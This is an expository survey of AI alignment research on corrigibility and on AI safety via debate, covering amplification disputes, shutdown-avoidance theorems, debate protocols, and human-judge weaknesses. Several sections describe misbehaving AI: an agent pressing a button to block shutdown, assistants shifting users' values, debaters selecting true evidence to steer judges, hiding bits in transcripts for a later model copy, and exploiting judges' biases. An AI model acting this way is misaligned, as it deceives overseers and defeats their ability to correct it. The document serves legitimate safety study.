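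Christiano awarded half of his $10,000 prize to this post and the discussion around it. He had himself said that amplification might not preserve corrigibility, and that this was one of the things that could ruin his approach.

In the discussion, Dai and Christiano turned out to mean different things by "corrigible". Dai had assumed that a corrigible system must be roughly as good as a person at understanding users and noticing ambiguity. Christiano meant a system that helps its user stay informed and in control as well as it can, however limited its abilities. By his definition, a clumsy assistant who misreads Oskar's wishes but would want to know about the mistake is corrigible. Dai later added a note at the top of the post warning readers about the difference. Christiano accepted that his earlier writing had been unclear, and called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his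 best guess about how amplification could work.

With Christiano's meaning, the first step of his plan looks less hopeless. The workers need only avoid a certain kind of search, and Dai had no strong intuition about whether a small set of simple questions could achieve this. The part of Dai's argument that still applies mainly concerns competence, the last step of the plan. A system that starts without most human knowledge of other people has to acquire it later, and until then it must either refuse many requests or make mistakes like the bank robbery. Dai suspected that even with roughly human general ability, such an AI would be either dangerous or not very useful.

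Christiano replied that understanding the user is only one of many factors in how dangerous an assistant is. But corrigibility depends partly on competence, because someone who can't tell what would upset the doctors may not realise that a plan needs their approval.

### Which billionaire?

Armstrong (2018) argues in *The limits of corrigibility* that over long periods a powerful system can't be corrigible without knowing human values. He imagines the valet of an ageing billionaire who wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look through all the albums, so the valet can influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. Showing him a representative selection instead seems more honest.

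But suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, and the valet knows he also likes flattery. Should the selection reflect this? Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is wrong about what he was like then. Should the valet follow what he wants now, what he would have wanted then, or what he wrongly thinks he would have wanted? The choice is harder still if he asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, since almost any lesson will shape what he values.

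Armstrong thinks it is pointless to forbid an AI from using threats, lies and other recognisable tricks if it can persuade anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. Its designers would then have to judge its influence by what people end up believing and valuing, which requires a standard for what they *should* end up valuing. An AI that had such a standard could pursue it directly, and corrigibility would add little. Armstrong does think weaker forms of corrigibility could help while people are still building safer systems.

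Christiano replied with a test in which the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it answers, "To get you to believe X," the user can tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI will change its behaviour. If it hides its aim, further questions should reveal inconsistencies unless it constructs elaborate lies. The test would therefore separate a system that is behaving corrigibly from one that is working hard to deceive its user, with few cases in between.

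Armstrong noted that truthful answers can also mislead. The valet could say, without lying, that he was helping the billionaire write the best will he could. Dai described a harder case, in which an entirely honest AI has a slightly biased view of moral philosophy and presents its arguments clearly. The user asks many questions, finds nothing wrong, and adopts a mistaken value.

It then matters which version of the user the system serves. If it defers to the user as they were at the beginning, nothing corrects it after it has changed their mind. Christiano agreed that a basin exists only around the *current* user. Dai answered that the basin can then move, because the AI can influence the person at its centre. The system would remain corrigible throughout, but small errors could add up to a large change in values.

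Christiano accepted that the user's values could shift in this way. He wants the AI to influence them only in ways the user wants, so that people are no worse off than if they reflected by themselves, and he regards the remaining risk as a separate, less urgent problem. Such shifts would weaken the fallback considerably, because the hospital can correct the system only by its own standards, and ten years of the system's advice may have partly shaped them.

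### A ship tested on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) accepts that corrections help but argues that they will stop too soon. Gillen compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They will soon fix every leak they find, but the customer needs a ship that will survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear. Lake tests alone can't show whether it will, so the builders also need a theory of waves, salt and metal.

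A flaw in an AI's corrigibility might not show until the AI has worked on many large research projects, improved itself with its engineers' approval, and thought about why it does what it does. For example, an assistant might defer to people out of habit, then abandon the habit after examining it. Before then, neither the assistant nor its engineers would see anything to correct. Training makes this worse, because engineers can remove a visible fault by training on examples of it without knowing whether they have removed its cause.

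In the calculation with 20 errors, corrections therefore remove half of the *visible* errors. If three of the 20 appear only in the storm, rounds on the lake will never remove them. Gillen works through various hypothetical designs, looking for faults that tests would miss, and concludes that corrigibility would almost certainly not survive. That is a reasonable way to find risks but a weak basis for near certainty. *The Veto Variable* notes that no existing result decides between Christiano's basin and its rivals.

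### Recent theorems

Since 2025, several researchers have proved results about corrigible agents. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) observes that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid changes to that goal, then shows how to modify nearly any goal to remove this reason.

Suppose an agent earns 10 points for reaching a target, but has an even chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way. It can take a detour to press a button that blocks such requests, but loses 1 point for doing so. Hudson lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to make the detour. The modified goal then gives each action the value it would have if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting, here 0.1.

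| Action | Original goal | Modified goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by going directly to the target and accepting any request. It receives its reward as soon as it chooses, so it gains nothing from staying switched on. Hudson proves that the modified goal is corrigible and that, under certain conditions, it does not reduce performance.

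Hudson's modified goal is narrower than Christiano's corrigibility. It makes the agent accept changes through designated channels, but whether the agent keeps people informed depends on its original goal. In the hospital case, publishing the list afterwards was easier than showing it first. An agent with the modified goal could still publish it afterwards, and would accept a correction if one happened to arrive.

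*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also by Nayebi, gives an agent five aims in strict order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. In the simplest version, the best policy is always to wait for approval before acting. Another theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and imperfect learning, but its bound on the probability of failure grows quickly with the number of rounds. If future rewards lose 10% of their value each round, the bound is about 17 times as large over ten rounds as over one, and about 1,700 times as large over fifty.

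Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are independent. In one example, the task does 2 units of harm and switching the agent off does 1. The agent waits for permission and an inattentive human always grants it, so the human loses 2 units every time even though the agent is perfectly corrigible. Corrigibility helps only people who pay attention, and in a large tree they have far more to watch.

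Both frameworks cover agents that create other agents. Hudson calls a goal *recursively* corrigible if it is corrigible and leads only to the creation of agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Nayebi defines creating an agent so that the new agent inherits all five aims, which makes it corrigible too. These guarantees apply to each agent individually and don't cover how the agents behave as a group.

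Two proofs from 2026 show that this gap matters for safety in general. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) shows that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. For instance, one might know the code for the hospital pharmacy while the other can switch off the pharmacy's camera. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) also find that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe as a group. They prove that even for a single agent with limited memory and a known design, predicting whether it will run a dangerous program is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. Hubinger first showed that HCH could solve problems in PSPACE, so checking the system may be as hard as any problem that proof shows it can solve.

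*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) directly studies corrigibility in a group. Two agents can each act or let a human choose for them, and they are unsure which game they are playing and how rational the human is. The system counts as corrigible if the only stable outcome is that both agents defer to the human. It is corrigible for some combinations of the agents' beliefs.

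When the agents can't interfere with each other, a more rational human makes them more willing to defer. But if they may be playing a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best move depends on the other's, a more rational human can make an agent less willing to defer. Dable-Heath and colleagues expect larger systems to be harder to analyse and probably less corrigible.

None of these theorems covers a tree like HCH. In all three models of corrigibility, the proof is about an agent's decision whether to accept human control. The workers in Christiano's example never make that decision. One reports what the user wants, another ranks some plans, and neither has an off-switch to protect or disable. A theorem about HCH would have to show which questions the workers can safely ask each other.

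## Using proofs that call on human judgement

The workers in Hubinger's proofs never have to decide whether a question is safe to ask, because the rules on their card cover every case in advance. Since 2023, researchers have proved theorems about debate in which the rules don't cover every step. At certain steps a person has to give a verdict, and the proof holds whatever the person decides. Readers can see from such a theorem where human judgement is used and how often.

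### Judgement as an oracle

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. They write M<sup>O</sup>(x) for the result of running a procedure M on a problem x with access to the oracle O. The procedure can be instructions in ordinary language, such as "leave out any study with a clear flaw", and the oracle then decides which studies have one. An oracle can also stand for search results or sensor readings, so not every oracle call relies on human judgement.

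In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, whoever proves the theorem also chooses what the human does. Here nobody chooses O. In the simplest case, the theorem has the form

∀ O, ∀ x: an honest debater can make the judge, who may consult O, return M<sup>O</sup>(x).

The proof can use the human's answers but can't replace the human with a rule, because it has to work for every possible set of answers.

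Hubinger's own proof would still work with the same change. We could add a third rule to the card: "If the machine asks a question, answer it as you think right." The induction holds as long as everyone who receives the same question gives the same answer, and HCH then computes what the machine would compute with those answers. So amplification does not require people to follow rules mechanically. But the main theorems that use human judgement concern debate, where the human answers far fewer questions than a tree of workers does.

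### Proofs that relativise

A proof *relativises* if it still works when everyone involved can consult the same arbitrary oracle. Some of the best-known proofs in complexity theory do not relativise, including the proof that IP = PSPACE. This theorem shows that a judge with limited time can reliably check the answer to any problem in PSPACE by asking a series of questions of a single powerful prover whom the judge doesn't trust. This would be an attractive basis for overseeing AI, since it needs only one model and no opponent.

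The proof works by turning logic into arithmetic. Let p be 1 if a patient is in pain and 0 if not, and let w be 1 if the patient wants an operation and 0 if not. "In pain and wants an operation" becomes p × w, and "in pain or wants an operation" becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − w). Both formulas give the right result for zeros and ones, but they also have values at other numbers, so if p = 5 and w = 3, the product is 15. The judge tests the prover at randomly chosen numbers like these. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so a false formula is likely to fail.

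If the formula includes a human verdict on whether it would be right to operate, a doctor can give a verdict for each of the four combinations of yes and no. But the doctor can't give one for a patient whose pain is 5 on a scale where 1 means "yes", so the judge has nothing to compare with the prover's claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations with access to a black box.

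The 2018 debate theorem does relativise, because its judge evaluates only the statements the two debaters actually make, and a person can give a verdict on those. When the computation includes human judgement, a second, competing model therefore replaces the algebra used in the single-prover proof.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving then worked, made this a rule of thumb. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the team as saying that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. Relativising isn't enough, though. The 2018 theorem holds for every oracle but still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

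### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that assumption for the honest debater. In their protocols, the honest side needs only about as much computation as it takes to run the procedure once, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge needs much less.

The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The prover writes out every step of the procedure, including the verdict it expects from the human wherever the procedure asks for one.
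2. The challenger points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, and asks the human if the step is a verdict.

If the prover's result is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest challenger can find it by running the procedure. A contract might contain 10,000 clauses that each need an expert's opinion, but the expert has to read only the clause in dispute. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows more generally that if people could judge a computation correctly with T queries to human judgement, a suitable debate needs only a constant number, however large T is.

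#### When people disagree

Real people don't all give the same verdict, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each answer as a random draw. Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, leave out studies with clear flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine their results statistically.

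For one study, the prover might state a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw. The two debaters then settle whether to leave the study out by each naming a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, so that neither can control the result alone. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. Since 0.3 is below 3/4, the debate continues as if a person had found a flaw.

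The challenger may object to the 3/4. If so, the judge puts the question to many people, and the prover wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 3/4. The number of answers the judge collects is

r = 192 d² log 100, where d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number.

K measures how strongly the final result depends on the oracle. If the probability of a "yes" moves by at most one percentage point on every question, the probability that the whole procedure returns "yes" moves by at most K points. For K = 1, d is 150, and with the natural logarithm

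r = 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19,900,000.

The tolerance is 1/(4d), or 1/600, so the prover wins if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of people find a flaw. The number of answers the judge needs, r, stays the same whether the procedure has a thousand steps or a trillion, as long as K doesn't change. But K can be as large as the number of steps, and r grows with the square of K. With K = 10, the judge needs about two billion answers.

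At one answer every ten seconds, one person would need about 28 years of full-time work to give even 2 × 10⁷ answers. With these constants, the protocol saves human effort only if the procedure would otherwise ask for more than 20 million verdicts. The constants probably shouldn't be taken literally, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose them to make a proof work. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked version of the proof, uses different constants. It proves that the protocol is correct, in the sense that it usually agrees with the procedure and its oracle, and it counts the questions each party asks.

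#### Who writes the procedure

The researcher in the caffeine example wrote the plan. In another version, the researcher only asks the question, and the prover writes, justifies and carries out the plan. The procedure M is then to check that each step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then execute the plan. The human can now reject a bad plan as well as a bad step, but only if the challenger disputes the right line.

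In both versions, the prover has to write out the whole argument, and someone must be able to check all of it in principle. For a large piece of software, the prover would have to document how and why every part works. This seriously limits the use of AI on problems whose full solution is too long to write down.

### Prover-estimator debate

Debaters can avoid writing everything out by splitting a claim into subclaims, choosing one, and repeating this until a person can judge what is left. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this process.

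When a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, a fast test can show that it is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these ten subclaims is false, but neither can find out which, so this is an *obfuscated argument*. An honest challenger who has to point to the false subclaim can only guess, and has to guess again each time the prover splits the chosen range.

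In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits the claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to examine next and must say whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains points if the next round of estimates, or the human's verdict in the last round, shows it was right, and loses points if it was wrong.

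If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't locate the flaw either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, for which the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split of the same kind, the error falls to one point, so the prover gains very little from the flaw.

The theorem requires that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't distinguish from the truth, on average over the questions. The proof constructs such an estimator, but the bound on its size contains the factor 2<sup>3q</sup>, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 with two subclaims and about a billion with ten.

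#### Stability

An honest prover can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the changes are related.

If a conclusion depends on ten steps all being right, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance of error in the conclusion, so ρ = 10. A vote among many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. When two thirds of a large set of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4.

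The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. If the only available argument is fragile, an honest prover may lose even though its claim is true, but a dishonest prover still can't expect to do well. In the hospital, some correct recommendations would therefore never be accepted.

The 2025 version of the main theorem contained an error. Its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given that others were true, while the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers found and fixed the mistake, then joined the revised version as authors. Summaries from 2025 may still use the old definition.

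It is not known how many important arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, pointed to independent evidence as a source of stability, but they were unsure whether a judge shown three pieces of evidence could tell if they were independent. In the discussion, Barnes objected that the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors accumulate, such as a mathematical proof. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments of this fragile kind while rejecting dishonest ones that look the same. Irving agreed, and hoped for more experiments with people.

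### Checking one paper out of 99

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In its example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and claims that a statistical assumption in it is justified. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of 99 published papers are correct and support it.

The prover states which of the 99 papers support the assumption. If it names 66, the challenger can choose one of them at random and check it. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so the prover's claims about at least 17 of the 66 are false. Each random check then has at least a 17/66 chance, or about 1/4, of finding a false claim. Ten such checks would find one about 95% of the time.

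If the prover names only 50 papers, a single false one overturns the majority, and the challenger must check all 50 to be sure. The last column of the table is the reciprocal of the chance, which Li and colleagues also call ρ.

| Papers said to support the assumption | False ones needed to overturn the majority | Chance that one random check finds a false one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
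| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The rules set a limit on ρ in advance. With a limit of 4, a prover who names 66 papers may continue, but one who names 60 loses immediately because the argument depends too much on each paper. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since an argument made of many uncertain human judgements shouldn't fail when one of them changes.

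Other ways of combining subclaims need a more general definition. Each subclaim i gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that every set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims is ρ, which mathematicians call the *fractional block sensitivity*. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, because any 17 of them can reverse the majority, so ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9. The challenger picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so the challenger picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ.

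#### Three levels deep

Each paper may need checking too, so the prover splits "this paper is correct and supports the assumption" into another 99 subclaims, then splits those again. The human judges only the one bottom-level subclaim that the debate reaches.

With three levels, there are 99³ = 970,299 subclaims at the bottom. If ρ is at most 4 at each level, the challenger follows a false claim all the way down with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64. To catch a false claim with 99% probability, the debaters would repeat the debate 293 times, with one human verdict each time.

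The earlier doubly-efficient protocol would need only one human verdict here, but the debaters might have to work through all 970,299 subclaims to find the one in dispute. The new protocol uses more human verdicts so that the debaters can do much less work. It also improves on prover-estimator debate. There, the estimator's best strategy may depend on the prover's, and the guarantee holds on average over many questions. In the new protocol, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and an honest challenger can expose a false answer to any individual question.

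#### A limit on black-box judgement

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better without learning something about how human judgement works. If ρ is at least 4 at every level and the questions at the bottom are all different, a checker who is wrong with probability at most ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρ<sup>d</sup>

queries for d levels. For three levels and a 10% chance of error, this is 0.8 × 64 = 51.2, so at least 52. The count includes the challenger's own queries as well as the judge's, which is why it doesn't contradict the single human verdict in doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol, the challenger makes the other queries by predicting what people would say.

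The bound follows from treating the human as a black box. The checker can't infer the answer to one question from the answer to another, so a few wrong answers could be anywhere. To do better, a designer would need to know how people's verdicts on different questions are related. Li and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE shows how much a verifier gains by looking inside the computation it checks, but they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement. The overseer in an amplification scheme may be a model that imitates a person, and this model does have code. But a proof that used the code would show what follows from the model's verdicts, which may differ from the person's.

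### Debate without an opponent

Chen and colleagues show that a proof can sometimes relativise without a second model. They object that debate needs two equally able models, the right incentives, and honesty on one side, which may all be unrealistic, so they looked for ways a single prover could convince a judge about a computation that consults human judgement.

This is impossible for computations in general, because if every verdict could reverse the result, the judge would have to check them all. But it is possible if the computation is *robust*, meaning the result stays the same when a small share of the verdicts change. If 66 of 99 papers are in favour, for example, any 16 verdicts can change without affecting the majority, so the judge can check a random sample. If the result tolerates changes in a share ε of the verdicts, their protocol of this kind that uses the fewest human verdicts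 needs a number proportional to 1/ε. Its guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. Other versions also cover provers with unlimited computing power, but they need more verdicts.

Robustness is closely related to stability, and Li and colleagues show that any robust way of combining verdicts has a ρ of at most about 1/ε. So even with a second model, we still need arguments that tolerate some errors. Chen and colleagues suggest making more computations robust by rephrasing a question or by putting it to several people and taking the majority answer.

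The paper also gives a protocol in which the judge needs to query the oracle only once, provided that a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple formula, gives the oracle's answers. This could work for a database, which mathematicians can convert into such a formula, but nobody has a formula for human judgements such as what a nurse thinks is cruel.

### Reading 23 bits

*Debate is efficient with your time* examines how little of a debate a judge needs to read. It defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge can read and still always reach the right decision.

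In a debate, a judge can check a computation made of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, by reading 23 bits. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger writes the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate it is, then three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. In general, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a computation with s gates. If the result depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge needs at least 20 bits in any debate. Choosing at random what to read could save only about three.

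This greatly reduces how much the judge has to read, but the checking involves no human judgement. For example, the judge checks that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 0, and Ruth and Carl would agree that it does. The paper lists as an open problem how much extra work it would take to add questions about human values. A claim that a scheme needs "only 23 queries" could therefore mean 23 verdicts from a person or 23 symbols that anybody could copy, and a reader needs to know which.

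### Swapping the judge

Replacing Ruth with Carl changed nothing in Hubinger's proofs, but it can change the result with an oracle. Suppose the hospital reviews its rule for giving out scarce beds by asking a person about each of 99 past cases, "Was this decision fair to both patients?" The hospital keeps the rule if most answers are yes. It would keep the rule if it asked Ruth, who answers yes 66 times, but drop it if it asked Carl, who answers yes 33 times. In symbols, M<sup>Ruth</sup>(x) ≠ M<sup>Carl</sup>(x).

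But the theorem holds for every oracle, including Carl. If the hospital had appointed him, the protocol would work just as well, and an honest debater would win by defending his verdicts. A proof that relativises applies to human judgement because it makes no assumption about the verdicts, so it can't show that they are good.

Even when Ruth is the judge, her values affect the result only if the procedure requires her to use them. If the question in each case were "Did the patient who got the bed gain more expected years of life?", she and Carl could look up the same figures and give the same answers. Whoever wrote the question would already have decided that years of life were what mattered.

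The rule for combining answers matters just as much. The table applies three rules to Ruth's 66 yeses and 33 noes.

| The hospital keeps its rule if … | Result | Answers that must change to reverse it | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a majority of answers are yes | Keeps it | 17 | 3.9 |
| at least two thirds are yes | Keeps it | 1 | 66 |
| every answer is yes | Drops it | 33 | 1 |

The first rule suits these protocols well because its result doesn't depend on any single answer. But this also means that one person's judgement can't decide the result. If Carl gave 16 of the 99 answers and Ruth the rest, the hospital would keep its rule even if he said no all 16 times where she would have said yes. This is reassuring while Carl is the odd one out, but Ruth would also fail to change the result if she were the only one of several judges to notice that something was wrong.

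The third rule gives every judge a veto. A debater can easily show that somebody objects, because one real objection is enough and the judge can check it. To show that nobody objects, though, a debater would have to defend 99 yes votes at once, any of which could reverse the result, so ρ = 99. With a limit of 4, the debater would lose even if all 99 people approved. Over three levels, a checker would need on the order of 99³ queries, so the protocol would save almost nothing. Many safety requirements have this form, including "no step in this plan deceives the doctors".

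In the protocols that split claims, a model also writes the subquestions. The participants agree beforehand on how to combine the answers, and a person must be able to check that the answers would settle the claim. Within those limits, the prover chooses what to ask. The judge sees one of perhaps a million subquestions and knows as little about its purpose as a worker in meta-execution does.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect people to answer questions only during training, so there may be no judge when the system is in use. Instead, the debaters predict what people would say, and the user accepts the prover's answer unless the challenger objects. Ruth's values can then affect a new patient only through what the models learned from her earlier answers.

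## Checking what a correct answer still leaves open

Suppose Ruth judges a debate about whether a damaged bridge is unsafe, and she correctly decides that it is. But one of the debaters chose much of the evidence she read, and nearly every page mentioned a missed inspection. She also becomes convinced that the maintenance firm is to blame, although nobody asked her about that or argued the other side. The theorems about debate guarantee the verdict, but they don't limit what else the judge learns while reaching it.

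### True evidence chosen for another purpose

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, by Holland, Zhu and Xue, uses a bridge like this one to separate two things a debater may pursue. The *task objective* is what the protocol rewards, which here is winning. A *latent objective* is any other effect of the conversation that the debater favours, such as making the firm look guilty. If Φ measures success at the task and Ψ measures success at the other aim, the debater maximises

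Φ + λΨ,

where λ is the weight it gives to the other aim. There are usually many ways to win. Holland and colleagues call a strategy *task-admissible* if it wins with at least some required probability γ. From all the strategies that meet this standard, the debater can choose the one that does most for its other aim, without causing a wrong verdict or breaking a rule.

Their appendix uses a search problem, which can be restated with bolts, to show how a correct answer can carry extra information. Suppose an inspector asks for any one cracked bolt, and 40 of the bridge's bolts are cracked. If neglect caused the damage, 30 of them are in the eastern half; otherwise, only 10 are. A debater who tests bolts at random and reports the first cracked one will name an eastern bolt with probability 3/4 if neglect was the cause and 1/4 if it wasn't. The inspector therefore learns a little about the cause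 (about 0.19 bits, if both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand). A debater who already knows the cause can reveal it completely, while still naming a bolt that really is cracked, by searching the eastern half first if the cause was neglect and the western half first if it wasn't.

#### A leak that adds up

The main theorems concern the version of doubly-efficient debate in which the prover states the probability of a "yes" at each step and the debaters draw an answer using that probability. Holland and colleagues consider a prover who estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if the hidden hypothesis is true and subtracts Δ if it is false.

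An honest opponent's own estimates are never exact, so it has to tolerate small differences. With K = 1 (and so d = 150, as in the earlier calculation), it objects only if the two estimates differ by at least 1/(2d), or 1/300. The theorem allows the prover any Δ below 1/(16d), or 1/2,400, which is about 0.04 percentage points. If the procedure would return "yes" 90% of the time, the biased prover still wins between 88.7% and 91.3% of its debates.

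The information it leaks is at least proportional to

h × min(1, Δ²T),

where T is the number of steps and h measures how uncertain the hidden hypothesis was at the start. Twice as many steps leak twice as much, until there is nothing left to reveal, and twice the bias leaks four times as much. But a prover who gets greedy and makes Δ too large will provoke an objection and lose, so there is a trade-off between winning and leaking.

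Suppose people are evenly split on every question and the debate has 5,760,000 steps. An unbiased prover would produce about 2,880,000 yes answers, give or take 1,200. A bias of 1/2,400 moves the expected number up or down by 2,400, so someone who checks whether more than half the answers are yes will guess the hidden hypothesis correctly about 98% of the time. A debate of this length is still well short of the 20 million verdicts at which the protocol starts to save human effort.

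Ruth would never notice 2,400 extra yeses among millions, but Holland and colleagues measure the information available in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it. Their theorem shows that a debate can carry a message to somebody who knows how to look for it, such as another copy of the debater that later reads the stored transcripts. It doesn't show that the judge's opinions will change. The debater who steers Ruth towards blaming the firm is a more familiar danger, but no theorem yet measures it.

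#### A check on persistent bias

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also object that the prover's reports over the last W steps have been wrong in the same direction. The judge upholds the objection if their average error is at least 1/(4d√W). Honest errors tend to cancel out, so a long window can expose a bias that is invisible at any single step. A prover with a bias of at least 1/(d√W) now wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an unbiased prover with a true claim still wins at least 3 in 5.

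Detecting a bias of 1/2,400 takes a window of 256 steps, and detecting one a tenth that size takes 25,600 steps. Longer windows mean more work for the judge. If each step in the window needs as many human answers as a single disputed step did (about 20 million), 256 steps need about five billion.

The check also catches a bias only if its sign stays the same. A prover could add Δ on odd steps and subtract it on even ones, and anyone who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues accept that their check limits the one strategy they studied and does not make transcripts confidential.

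### X and only X

Yudkowsky described a closely related difficulty, the "X-and-only-X" problem, in his 2018 critique of amplification. In his Rubik's Cube example, X is solving the cube, and the hidden phone signals are one of countless possible extras that no simple test can rule out.

He expected this to put careful developers at a disadvantage. A careless team can use the test for X as a reward and start training today, while a careful team has to solve new research problems first. He thought such difficulties could plausibly add two years to a project.

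Christiano answered that this kind of training optimises the agent only for X, but may well produce an agent that is itself optimising for some Y, and whose actions serve both. He proposed to deal with this using two unsolved techniques on which his induction depends. The first is informed oversight, perhaps through a second model that shares the agent's weights and explains what the agent is doing. The second is reliability, without which an agent might add something only to the programs that people don't inspect.

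The overseer would want to know why the program in the cube example writes to memory in such an odd rhythm, and why the debater in the bridge example chose those pages.

Debate theorems don't provide either step. A judge in a debate sees what the debaters write. In the bridge case, everything they write is true, and the problem is why it was selected, which the judge can't see. Christiano's overseer also has to be more capable than the agent it oversees, but a debate judge is weaker than both debaters. So designers who rely on a debate proof still need another way to find out what their debaters are trying to do.

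### When the judge is wrong

The oracle theorems hold whatever the human answers, so they also guarantee that the human's mistakes carry over into the system's answers. If Ruth and everyone like her would misread a certain clause in a contract, a debater has to defend the misreading to win.

*AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that researchers have paid remarkably little attention to the human judgements that all this training depends on. Their work for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. The examples in the table apply them to the hospital.

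| Bottleneck | How it might affect a judge at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | Ruth rates a plan higher when she reads it after a terrible one. |
| Plural and contested values | Ruth and a colleague disagree about whether age should count. |
| Limited attention and throughput | Ruth skims the last forty of the day's files. |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Ruth can't tell what would have happened to Oskar without the bed. |
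| Expertise-limited verification | Ruth can't tell whether a surgeon's claim is true. |

Some of these do little damage if the errors are random. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer might one day make that an AI system trained through debate is safe. They expect random errors to cancel out during training but worry about systematic ones, because a debater can learn to seek out questions people reliably get wrong. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, call this kind of exploitation *judge hacking*.

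Collecting more evidence doesn't always help either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that debate may fail on difficult safety research because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. If ten experiments all rely on the same faulty test for honesty, a judge may count them as ten reasons to trust a model when they amount to one.

#### Experiments with human judges

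Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: it relied on first impressions, padded its speeches, used jargon or included a fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

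The design probably favoured the tricks. The researchers kept only those manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six language models. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so no opponent pointed out the fallacies, although debate is supposed to work because opponents do this. The experiment shows that people fall for such tricks when nobody points them out, but not how well a trained opponent could protect people from them.

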